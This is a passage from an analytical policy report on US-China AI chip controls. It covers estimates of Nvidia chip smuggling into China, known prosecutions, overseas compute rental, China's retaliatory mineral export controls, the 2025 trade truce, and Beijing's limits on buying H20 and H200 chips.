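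The chips also got better. Epoch AI thinks about half of those that arrived in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so the amount of smuggled computing power tripled, from the equivalent of 159,000 H100s to 480,000. The 2025 total is more than half of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. For the whole period to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

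Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so all these figures are extrapolated from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled two routes into China: resellers in third countries that pass on small batches, and cloud companies that buy in bulk and send on part of what they buy. It took the size of these operations mainly from press reports. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

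Epoch AI reached its total of 660,000 by blending two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, on the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then divided the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public, to get 530,000. Its middle guess for that share is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, on the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by a range of plausible yearly sales and added an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen, to get 700,000.

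The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The estimates depend most on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI considers both a tenth and four-fifths possible, and the true total would be eight times as large at the lower rate as at the higher one.

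Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap would appear if sellers in Malaysia hid the servers' destination and buyers in China had no need to hide their origin. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap supports the larger estimates without proving them.

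### Prosecutions and other known cases

A few cases account for most of the chips that investigators and journalists have traced. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's, and the values are what the manufacturer would have charged.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | $2.5 billion | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | $1.7 billion | Press investigation |
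| Aperia and Li Ming | about 15,600 | $390 million | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | – | US plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | – | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | – | US charges |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department alleges that several Supermicro employees directed $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, and that this company sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically links only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI models the share that reached China as anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

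In its April 2026 list, Epoch AI cites a plea deal only for Hao Global and notes that most of the allegations still had to be proved in court. The case with the strongest support is therefore one of the smallest, with about 1 per cent of the chips in the table.

Of the large smuggling cases, the one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the least certain. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has shown this publicly. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and had delayed the listing for months.

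Public shipping records show much less. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi could count only the shipments whose records mention the chips.

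### Renting chips abroad

Export controls apply mainly to things that leave a country. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia while the company sends code and data and receives results over the internet. The October 2023 rules covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but did not stop an American or Malaysian owner from renting chips to them. Epoch AI notes that such rentals were generally legal if the provider respected limits on certain end uses and checked its customers against sanctions lists.

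Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a piece for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them, because selling reduced the US lead for little benefit. A foreign owner can also cut off a customer in a crisis, which is impossible once the chips are in a Chinese data centre. Washington paid little attention to these rentals until 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap in the rules. The Commerce Department closed the gap in November.

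By then the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The Russian news site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute expected the total available to Chinese users to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. On these figures, renting would account for over 40 per cent of the growth.

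The Institute's figure for smuggling is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. Seven per cent of 8.8 million is about 620,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already delivered by the end of 2025. Either the Institute believes fewer chips have been smuggled than Epoch AI does, or it expected smuggling to nearly stop.

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that the American lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and also withdrew the licences for H200 chips. With the same measures, the lead in 2030 would be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grew slowly and fivefold if it grew fast. Some of the doubling in 2027 would come from withdrawing the licences, so it overstates the effect of evasion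 alone. Even so, evasion has probably eased the shortage considerably, and with it the pressure on Chinese developers to make do with Huawei's chips. Among 22 notable models with known hardware that Chinese organisations had developed on their own by 2025, CNAS found only two that had been trained on Chinese chips.

### Traders, universities and the government

Most of the people in the known cases appear to have been motivated by profit. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what the Bureau of Industry and Security spent in a year on enforcing export controls. The trade includes big operators and many small ones. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in China, many of which sold only dozens of chips a month, according to Epoch AI's summary. Their customers include ordinary businesses. One broker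 arranged a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s on behalf of an electrical appliance maker.

Buyers with military ties have also obtained restricted chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the US put it on the Entity List in 2001. The Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) found an October 2026 procurement record showing that the university's management school bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power on Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. Two of them gave its cybersecurity school access to eight H200s for seven months to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning.

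The purchase record does not confirm delivery or the origin of the chips, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out. The rental contracts give a better clue to smuggling. The university signed its two H200 rental contracts in January 2026, the month Washington began to consider licences for that chip. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) reports that in April the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any H200s under the looser rules. If the rented H200s were in China in January, someone had almost certainly smuggled them there. But the servers may have been abroad, since the contracts do not make their location clear. Older chips in such records are weaker evidence of smuggling, because they may have entered China legally before the controls covered them.

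Other universities bought restricted chips too. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, including a purchase of four A800s by Beihang University, which works closely with the aerospace and defence industries. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is about 0.01 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate. The records show that military-linked institutions can get these chips, but not that they are the main buyers. The real military share could be much larger, since the armed forces are unlikely to publish their more sensitive purchases.

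The Chinese government clearly tolerates some of the smuggling. Selling the chips is legal in China. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Financial Times, July 2025) found traders advertising them openly on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two of the country's biggest social media platforms. Public universities post their purchases of the chips on official websites. If the Malaysian servers did contain smuggled chips, Chinese customs officers recorded billions of dollars' worth of them as ordinary imports.

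Beijing could tolerate chip smuggling without directing it, and its efforts to steer buyers towards domestic chips work against the trade. Lohn describes Chinese companies as smuggling despite both US and Chinese restrictions, and thinks the Communist Party accepts near-term shortages to build up domestic suppliers. Organising the smuggling would undermine that policy. Officials may want Huawei to have the large, visible orders and be content for AI developers to find better chips quietly, but that is a guess about their motives.

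Megaspeed is the main case that could point to a larger role for the state. Kondi found that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China, and reports in November 2026 alleged that its chief executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in prepared remarks that he had not believed she was a spy. Even if the allegation is true, it would not show that the state ordered any diversion of chips, because an intelligence service might have wanted her access to Nvidia for other reasons.

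### A market with a markup

Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the university records fit this. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 each for three H100s in September 2026, while the Singapore charges imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s cost about $61,500 each, well above the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes for a B300, a much faster chip.

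Rents inside China look low by comparison. Northwestern Polytechnical's H200 rental contracts each cost about 440,000 yuan for eight chips over seven months, or about $1.50 per chip per hour. The university later paid almost exactly the same amount to buy a single chip. An owner who paid that price and charged that rent would need more than four years to earn the money back, even with free electricity. The companies that rent out chips probably paid much less, or have more chips than they can rent out. The controls have made these chips more expensive to buy, but there is only weak evidence that they have raised the cost of using them.

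Events in 2025 suggest that denial increased smuggling. In April, Washington restricted Nvidia's reduced-performance H20 chip. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally over the next three months. After Washington lifted the restriction in July, grey-market demand appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. The restriction was probably only part of the reason for the surge, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were becoming widely available at the same time and would have attracted smugglers anyway.

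The controls worked like a price increase for most of the known participants, few of whom needed instructions from Beijing. Server company employees, brokers and cloud providers earned the markup, and Chinese companies and universities paid it or rented computing power instead.

Smugglers also depend on a large legal trade. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 equals about 6 per cent of those Nvidia made that year, and smugglers only had to divert them on their way to a buyer. There is no such trade in the weights of closed AI models, so someone would have to steal them. But one stolen copy would be enough, whereas every chip has to be smuggled in.

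## Export bans on minerals and measures against foreign companies

Most people in the smuggling trade were acting for themselves, but the Chinese state has also retaliated directly. Since 2023 it has responded to US trade measures by restricting mineral exports and penalising foreign companies, beginning with a security review of one American chipmaker. By October 2025 China was claiming the right to license goods made anywhere in the world with Chinese rare earths. The United States then suspended one of its own export controls in a deal that also suspended the Chinese rules, but it kept its chip controls. The Chinese measure that did the most visible damage, the rare-earth licensing of April 2025, was mainly a response to tariffs.

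### Triggers and delays

*Security Holism* (Combs, 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, matches China's mineral controls with the foreign measures that came before them. The table uses that timeline and adds the Micron review and the events of autumn 2025.

| Foreign measure | Chinese measure | Days between | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first US chip package | 31 March 2023: security review of Micron | 175 | Chip control |
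| 30 June 2023: Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 | Chip control |
| 17 October 2023: second US chip package | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 | Chip control |
| 2 December 2024: third US chip package | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 | Chip control |
| 1 February 2025: extra 10 per cent US tariff | 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | 3 | Tariff |
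| 2 April 2025: US tariffs on all countries | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 | Tariff |
| 29 September 2025: US rule on affiliates of listed firms | 9 October 2025: rare-earth rules with worldwide reach | 10 | Export control, not limited to chips |

The first two delays depend heavily on which event is treated as the trigger. Japan finalised its own limits on chipmaking equipment on the day Beijing opened the Micron review, and the gallium and germanium licences came 269 days after the first US package. Combs attributes the early delays to the time China needed to build a legal system for export controls. The country's Export Control Law took effect only in December 2020. The detailed regulations, which created a single list of controlled goods and a register of foreign companies similar to the Entity List, came into force on 1 December 2024. The third US package followed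 a day later, and China's ban came the day after that.

Combs thinks officials probably prepared the recent controls in advance and waited for a suitable occasion. If so, Beijing already wanted such controls, and the US measures determined when it used them. Chinese officials have also become more open about the link between their controls and US measures. They formally justify every control on grounds of national security or non-proliferation, but in defending the December 2024 ban, the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and putting Chinese companies on sanctions lists.

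The graphite licences are a weaker case, because they fit a dispute over electric vehicles at least as well as one about chips. The European Union had opened an investigation into Chinese electric vehicles on 4 October 2023, and graphite is the heaviest component of their batteries. Beijing also imposed some controls without any obvious trigger. In August 2024 it announced that antimony exports would need licences, which Combs reads as a general warning at a time of rising tension. In December 2023 it blocked exports of rare-earth processing technology to protect Chinese industry from foreign competitors.

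Beijing responded to the chip controls in kind, by restricting materials that chipmakers need. It responded to tariffs differently. Combs explains that China first matched the US tariff rates exactly. But China sells far more to the United States than it buys, so equal rates hurt it more, and it used minerals to make up the difference. This explains the timing of the April 2025 rare-earth licences better than Triolo's view that they were a reaction to accumulated chip controls, though those controls may help explain why Beijing had the licences ready.

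### The case against Micron

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced its review of the American memory maker Micron in a notice of a few lines that did not identify a product or a fault. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project that translated the notice, found the legal basis for the review unclear. The published rules required operators of critical infrastructure to request a review of equipment they planned to buy, but did not say that the regulator could, on its own initiative, examine everything a supplier sold in China.

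Seven weeks later the regulator said it had found "relatively serious" risks in Micron's products and warned operators of critical infrastructure against buying them (Bloomberg, 2023). The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact" (Axios, *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk*, 2023).

Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor whom DigiChina quotes, gave another reason for the review. Under Chinese rules, a supplier can be a security risk if politics or trade disputes might interrupt its deliveries, and the US government had often changed its export rules. By that reasoning, almost any American chipmaker is a risk, because the government might forbid the deliveries. Chinese media also accused Micron of lobbying for the US controls.

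Micron's server-chip business in China never recovered. In October 2025 Jin and Goh reported, in *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say*, that the company would stop supplying most Chinese data centres. It still earned $3.4 billion in mainland China in its last business year, 12 per cent of its revenue, partly from car and phone makers. Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC took over the lost business. The measure therefore did China little harm, and it may have been industrial policy as much as punishment. It did not make Washington more cautious either, since the second, stricter chip package came five months after the verdict.

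### How a mineral licence gives leverage

A licence requirement is less drastic than a ban but gives officials more control. The exporter has to tell the commerce ministry who will use the material and for what purpose. The ministry can then approve the sale, refuse it or delay its decision. Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that the ministry approved most gallium applications at first. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), the early licences were still useful to Beijing because they showed officials how much of each mineral left the country and how foreign industry reacted.

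China's position in minerals comes mainly from refining. In 2023 it was the world's largest producer of 39 minerals, according to the US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), but its shares of world reserves were much smaller than its shares of output. Gallium is the extreme case, with China making 99 per cent of the world's primary (unrecycled) supply. Refiners recover gallium in tiny amounts while turning bauxite into aluminium or processing zinc ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making it between 2013 and 2016, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). China also supplies more than 90 per cent of US demand for rare earths, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

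China gives up very little income by withholding some of these materials. US imports of gallium metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025. But the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, according to *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. The metals matter because some products cannot be made without them. Radar and other military electronics often use chips made from gallium compounds, and Schnebele reports that these compounds have no effective substitute in many defence applications.

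A trader in a third country could get around such a ban by buying Chinese gallium legally and reselling it to the United States. The December 2024 notice therefore made anyone in any country legally liable for passing the controlled goods from China to an American buyer (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024). The United States had already claimed similar authority, as in its rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei.

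China cannot easily inspect companies in other countries, but it can threaten to stop supplying them. After imposing rare-earth controls in April 2025, Beijing reportedly wrote to South Korean manufacturers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods, demanding that they stop selling equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors. The letters reportedly warned of unspecified penalties. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites South Korean media for this account.

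### The affiliates rule and the October 2025 controls

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department announced the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions on Entity List firms to any company that those firms, separately or together, owned at least 50 per cent of (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Previously a listed company could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Because the rule did not name the subsidiaries it covered, exporters had to find out who owned their customers.

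China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour after the announcement and promised "necessary measures". Ten days later it issued controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The most ambitious of them required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before exporting certain products from one foreign country to another. It applied to three groups of goods:

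- foreign products in which Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value
- foreign products made with Chinese technology for mining or refining rare earths or making magnets from them
- listed rare-earth items that originally came from China

The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries in which a listed company held 50 per cent or more. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, and AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs points out that these categories closely follow the US chip controls. The logic threshold matches the October 2022 US rules, though the US threshold for flash memory was stricter, at 128 layers.

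Case-by-case review would have let Chinese officials ask chipmakers and their suppliers about their products and customers, and delay any shipment they chose, though it would not have stopped the production of advanced chips. Few of these companies could have avoided the rule, because chip factories use rare earths throughout. Dysprosium keeps the magnets in lithography machines strong at high temperatures. Linings made of yttrium compounds protect the walls of plasma etching chambers from corrosion. According to Geopolitechs, ASML was lobbying the Dutch and US governments to find alternatives.

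The parts of the rule that covered foreign-made products were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but the truce suspended them before then. Nobody knows how strictly Beijing would have enforced them. Earlier that year, the Carnegie Endowment had doubted that China could match the American system for policing trade abroad, which rests on much longer experience.

The affiliates rule was probably the main trigger, but other disputes overlapped with it. In September Washington had added dozens of Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and it was about to charge port fees on Chinese ships. Rules as detailed as those of 9 October must also have taken longer than ten days to write. The clause on subsidiaries is the best evidence of a direct link, since it copies the 50 per cent threshold that Washington had just introduced. The affiliates rule was also unusually provocative because the US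 Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly assured China after trade talks in Madrid in mid-September that there would be no new technology restrictions.

### Effects on prices and factories

China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare-earth exports caused shortages across US car supply chains within weeks, according to a Reuters report in Inside Retail. Carmakers use rare-earth magnets in electric motors and many smaller parts, and the lack of one cheap component can stop a factory. Analysts told Reuters that these shortages helped bring President Trump into negotiations.

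The gallium ban had a slower effect. Hart and Funaiole report that the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. China's total exports of the raw metal fell 94 per cent in 2025. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had received permits to export to customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States.

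Yet American buyers did not run out of gallium. Schnebele estimates that US imports rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to 25,000 in 2025, more than the 19,000 kilograms that American industry used. Some of that increase may be the same metal counted more than once, because one large supplier has plants in both Canada and the United States and probably ships gallium back and forth between them. Much of the rest came from countries that recover gallium from factory scrap, a source that depends on earlier Chinese supply. Smugglers also brought in some gallium. An American company reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling it and sending it through third countries, much as traders smuggle Nvidia chips into China.

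Even at the record price, a year's supply of gallium for all of American industry would cost about $35 million. Most users can afford gallium at that price, so the serious danger is a physical shortage, especially for weapons. A single THAAD missile-defence battery needs roughly 77 kilograms. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, which are harder to replace than the metal, fell by about a quarter in 2025.

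China bears some of the cost of its controls. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that the Chinese price of one important rare-earth oxide rose by about 40 per cent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. Traders held back stock because they expected shortages, and Chinese magnet makers had to pay more. But the price of gallium inside China stayed steady, which suggests that domestic prices do not rise for every mineral.

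### The terms of the truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Most of the published terms come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | China's commitments | US commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October 2025 rules; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year |
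| Tariffs | Suspend the retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Cut the tariffs linked to fentanyl by 10 percentage points; keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended |
| Shipping | Withdraw countermeasures and sanctions on shipping companies | Suspend port fees on Chinese ships for a year |
| Companies | End investigations of US chip companies; suspend or remove penalties imposed since March 2025; let the chipmaker Nexperia resume exports from China | None listed |
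| Other | Stop shipments of certain fentanyl ingredients; buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | None listed |

Washington also dropped a threatened extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

The most notable US concession was suspending the affiliates rule on 10 November, only six weeks after it took effect. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) notes that the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the rule, this suggests that the decision came from the trade negotiators. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

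The United States did not commit to changing any of the three chip packages. The truce mostly returned both countries' export controls to where they had been in mid-September 2025, before the affiliates rule and China's response to it.

China also conceded less than the White House claimed. The White House called the general licences "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that press reports suggested otherwise. According to Hart and Funaiole, the Chinese ministry suspended its December 2024 policy of near-automatic refusal but did not mention the 2023 licensing requirements, so exporters still needed permission. The ban on dual-use exports to US military users, from the same notice, also stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).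 China has extended the suspension of the refusal policy to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Beijing treated its penalties on American companies similarly. It ended those imposed on 4 March 2025 under its "unreliable entity list", a register of foreign companies that it can bar from trading with or investing in China. It only suspended those of 4 April, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that suspension allows Chinese exporters to apply for a licence to supply 16 American organisations on a separate export control list.

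By May 2026, half a year into the truce, very little Chinese gallium was reaching the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: the ministry may have a backlog of applications, worry about military use, want to help Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, or want to keep something to bargain with. A backlog is the least convincing explanation, because AXT received permits for Asia and Europe. AXT said that the ministry considers its American customers to be "dual use", which points to military concerns, though the ministry could also use such concerns as a pretext for withholding permits to gain leverage. Because the ministry has discretion over each sale, Beijing can keep to the truce's formal terms and still limit supply.

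### Nexperia, antitrust and Order No. 834

Beijing can restrict exports of manufactured goods as well as minerals, as it did with Nexperia's chips. Nexperia is a Dutch company whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List. Many of its chips, which are simple, cheap components that carmakers use in large numbers, are processed in China. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. The immediate trigger was the Dutch decision, but the affiliates rule would also have applied to Nexperia because of its owner. In its deal with Washington, Beijing agreed to let the exports resume.

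Antitrust law gives Beijing another way to pressure foreign companies. On 10 October 2025, the day after the rare-earth announcements, China's market regulator opened a case against Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, alleging that it had failed to report its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip designer. Three weeks later, according to the White House, China agreed as part of a trade deal to end its antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. The Qualcomm case may have had legal merit, but China's willingness to trade such cases away suggests that it was using them at least partly as leverage.

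Beijing also added TechInsights to the unreliable entity list on 9 October. This Canadian company takes chips apart to find out who made them, and it had exposed the foreign parts in Huawei's Ascend chips. Most of the other companies added that day worked in defence. Beijing could resent TechInsights for its own actions, as it could Micron, which Chinese media accused of lobbying for controls. But it penalised both companies during disputes between governments. All seven triggers in the table of measures were public acts of governments, and none was a company's decision to guard its technology more carefully.

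In April 2026, during the truce, the State Council (China's cabinet) gave officials much broader powers. Order No. 834, published on 7 April, lets them take legal action against companies they consider harmful to China's supply chains. More than 15 agencies share the monitoring, according to The Next Web. The order and a second regulation that month, aimed at what Beijing calls "unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction", together let officials refuse people entry, expel them and seize assets.

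Under these rules, a foreign company may break Chinese law by obeying a US law that requires it to stop supplying a Chinese customer. It may also face an investigation if it moves its purchasing out of China to reduce its risks. Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, told Reuters that the Chinese government had not asked businesses for their views before the rules took effect.

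Order No. 834 has no clear trigger and is better understood as preparation than as a reply to a US measure. Members of Congress had introduced the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines five days earlier. Although that timing fits the pattern of the earlier measures, five days is far too short to prepare a regulation involving so many agencies. Since the truce began, Beijing has also announced controls on silver and barred Chinese companies from using some American and Israeli cybersecurity software. Officials have held initial talks about limiting exports of advanced equipment for making solar panels. Speaking to Reuters, Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, summed up the approach as "if you want peace, prepare for war".

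### Whether the leverage will last

Many in Beijing probably regard 2025 as a success. China restricted rare earths, American factories ran short, and within months Washington had suspended an export control and reduced a tariff. Camba thinks rare-earth restrictions will lose their effect over time, but accepts that they got the affiliates rule paused. Beijing has seen the restrictions work and has since passed laws that extend them, so it is likely to use them again.

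Retaliation has worked much less well against the chip controls. China acted against Micron and imposed licensing requirements on gallium and graphite before the third US chip package, but these measures did not prevent it. The December 2024 ban responded directly to that package, which remained in force after both the ban and the truce. The one export control that Washington suspended was new and not yet settled policy. Beijing also won that suspension when the dispute covered tariffs, ships and soybeans, which gave the two governments more concessions to exchange.

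Camba argues that China's leverage will wear out mainly because customers look for other suppliers after a shock. High prices and fear of another cut-off make mines and refineries outside China worth building, and governments help to pay for them. When China briefly cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers. The United States has now bought stakes in mineral companies and is supporting refineries in California, Texas and Utah. Governments and companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Camba argues that US chip controls last longer because American chips keep improving, so China has to keep catching up.

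The Japanese example also shows how slow this process is. Fifteen years after that dispute, China still supplied more than 90 per cent of US demand for rare earths. Camba expects new projects to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity. He expects heavy rare earths to take longest, because they are difficult to separate and the market for them is small. Six of the seven elements that Beijing restricted in April 2025 are heavy rare earths. Hart and Funaiole do not expect new gallium plants to reach full output before mid-2027.

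China can also make its competitors unprofitable. Cheap Chinese supply has driven foreign producers out of mineral markets before. According to Schnebele, China has the capacity to produce 1.6 million kilograms of primary gallium a year and produced 900,000 in 2025. The unused capacity is more than 35 times what American industry consumes. If Beijing let exports resume, the price outside China would probably collapse, and a new plant in Louisiana or Australia might need public money to survive.

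Camba's comparison is also somewhat one-sided. A US ban gives Chinese chip factories a reason to pay for domestic tools, just as a Chinese ban gives American customers a reason to pay for new refineries, and CSIS thinks US bans have already had this effect. Refineries are easier to build than lithography machines, so Camba is probably right that China's leverage will fade first. But that will take most of a decade, and Beijing can use it several more times before then.

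The United States reportedly held back new technology restrictions while negotiating with China in the summer of 2025, and some news outlets said the White House had told the Commerce Department to do so. If those reports are right, the threat of another mineral cut-off had begun to influence which new controls the United States was willing to issue, even though China had failed to get the existing ones removed.

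## China's limits on buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

In 2025 and 2026 the US government twice let Nvidia sell previously withheld AI chips to China. Both times the Chinese government discouraged or blocked most of the purchases, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. By early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. The Chinese government's main motive was probably to keep part of the market for Chinese chipmakers. It has let in small numbers of H200s for training AI models, the task at which Chinese chips are weakest.

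### The H20's return in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, for China after the October 2023 rules. When Washington began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. In July Washington agreed to grant licences for the chip.

Within weeks, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that had reviewed Micron, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, meaning hidden ways to access or control them.

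The expected sales did not follow. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China that quarter if "geopolitical" problems eased. It had already sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's record of the earnings call. In November Nvidia blamed disappointing Chinese orders on geopolitics and growing competition, according to Alpha Spread. Nvidia was still dealing with both governments at the time, so these figures do not separate the effect of Beijing's warnings from other causes.

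That same month, Beijing banned foreign AI chips, including Nvidia's, from state-funded data centres. Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) could still build with foreign chips, so Beijing had to issue separate instructions to limit their purchases.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. It was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The announcement also covered a comparable AMD chip.

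The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had by default refused licences to export such chips to China. Now they would judge each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 for "total processing performance", which combines the speed and precision of its arithmetic, and had a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 was below both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

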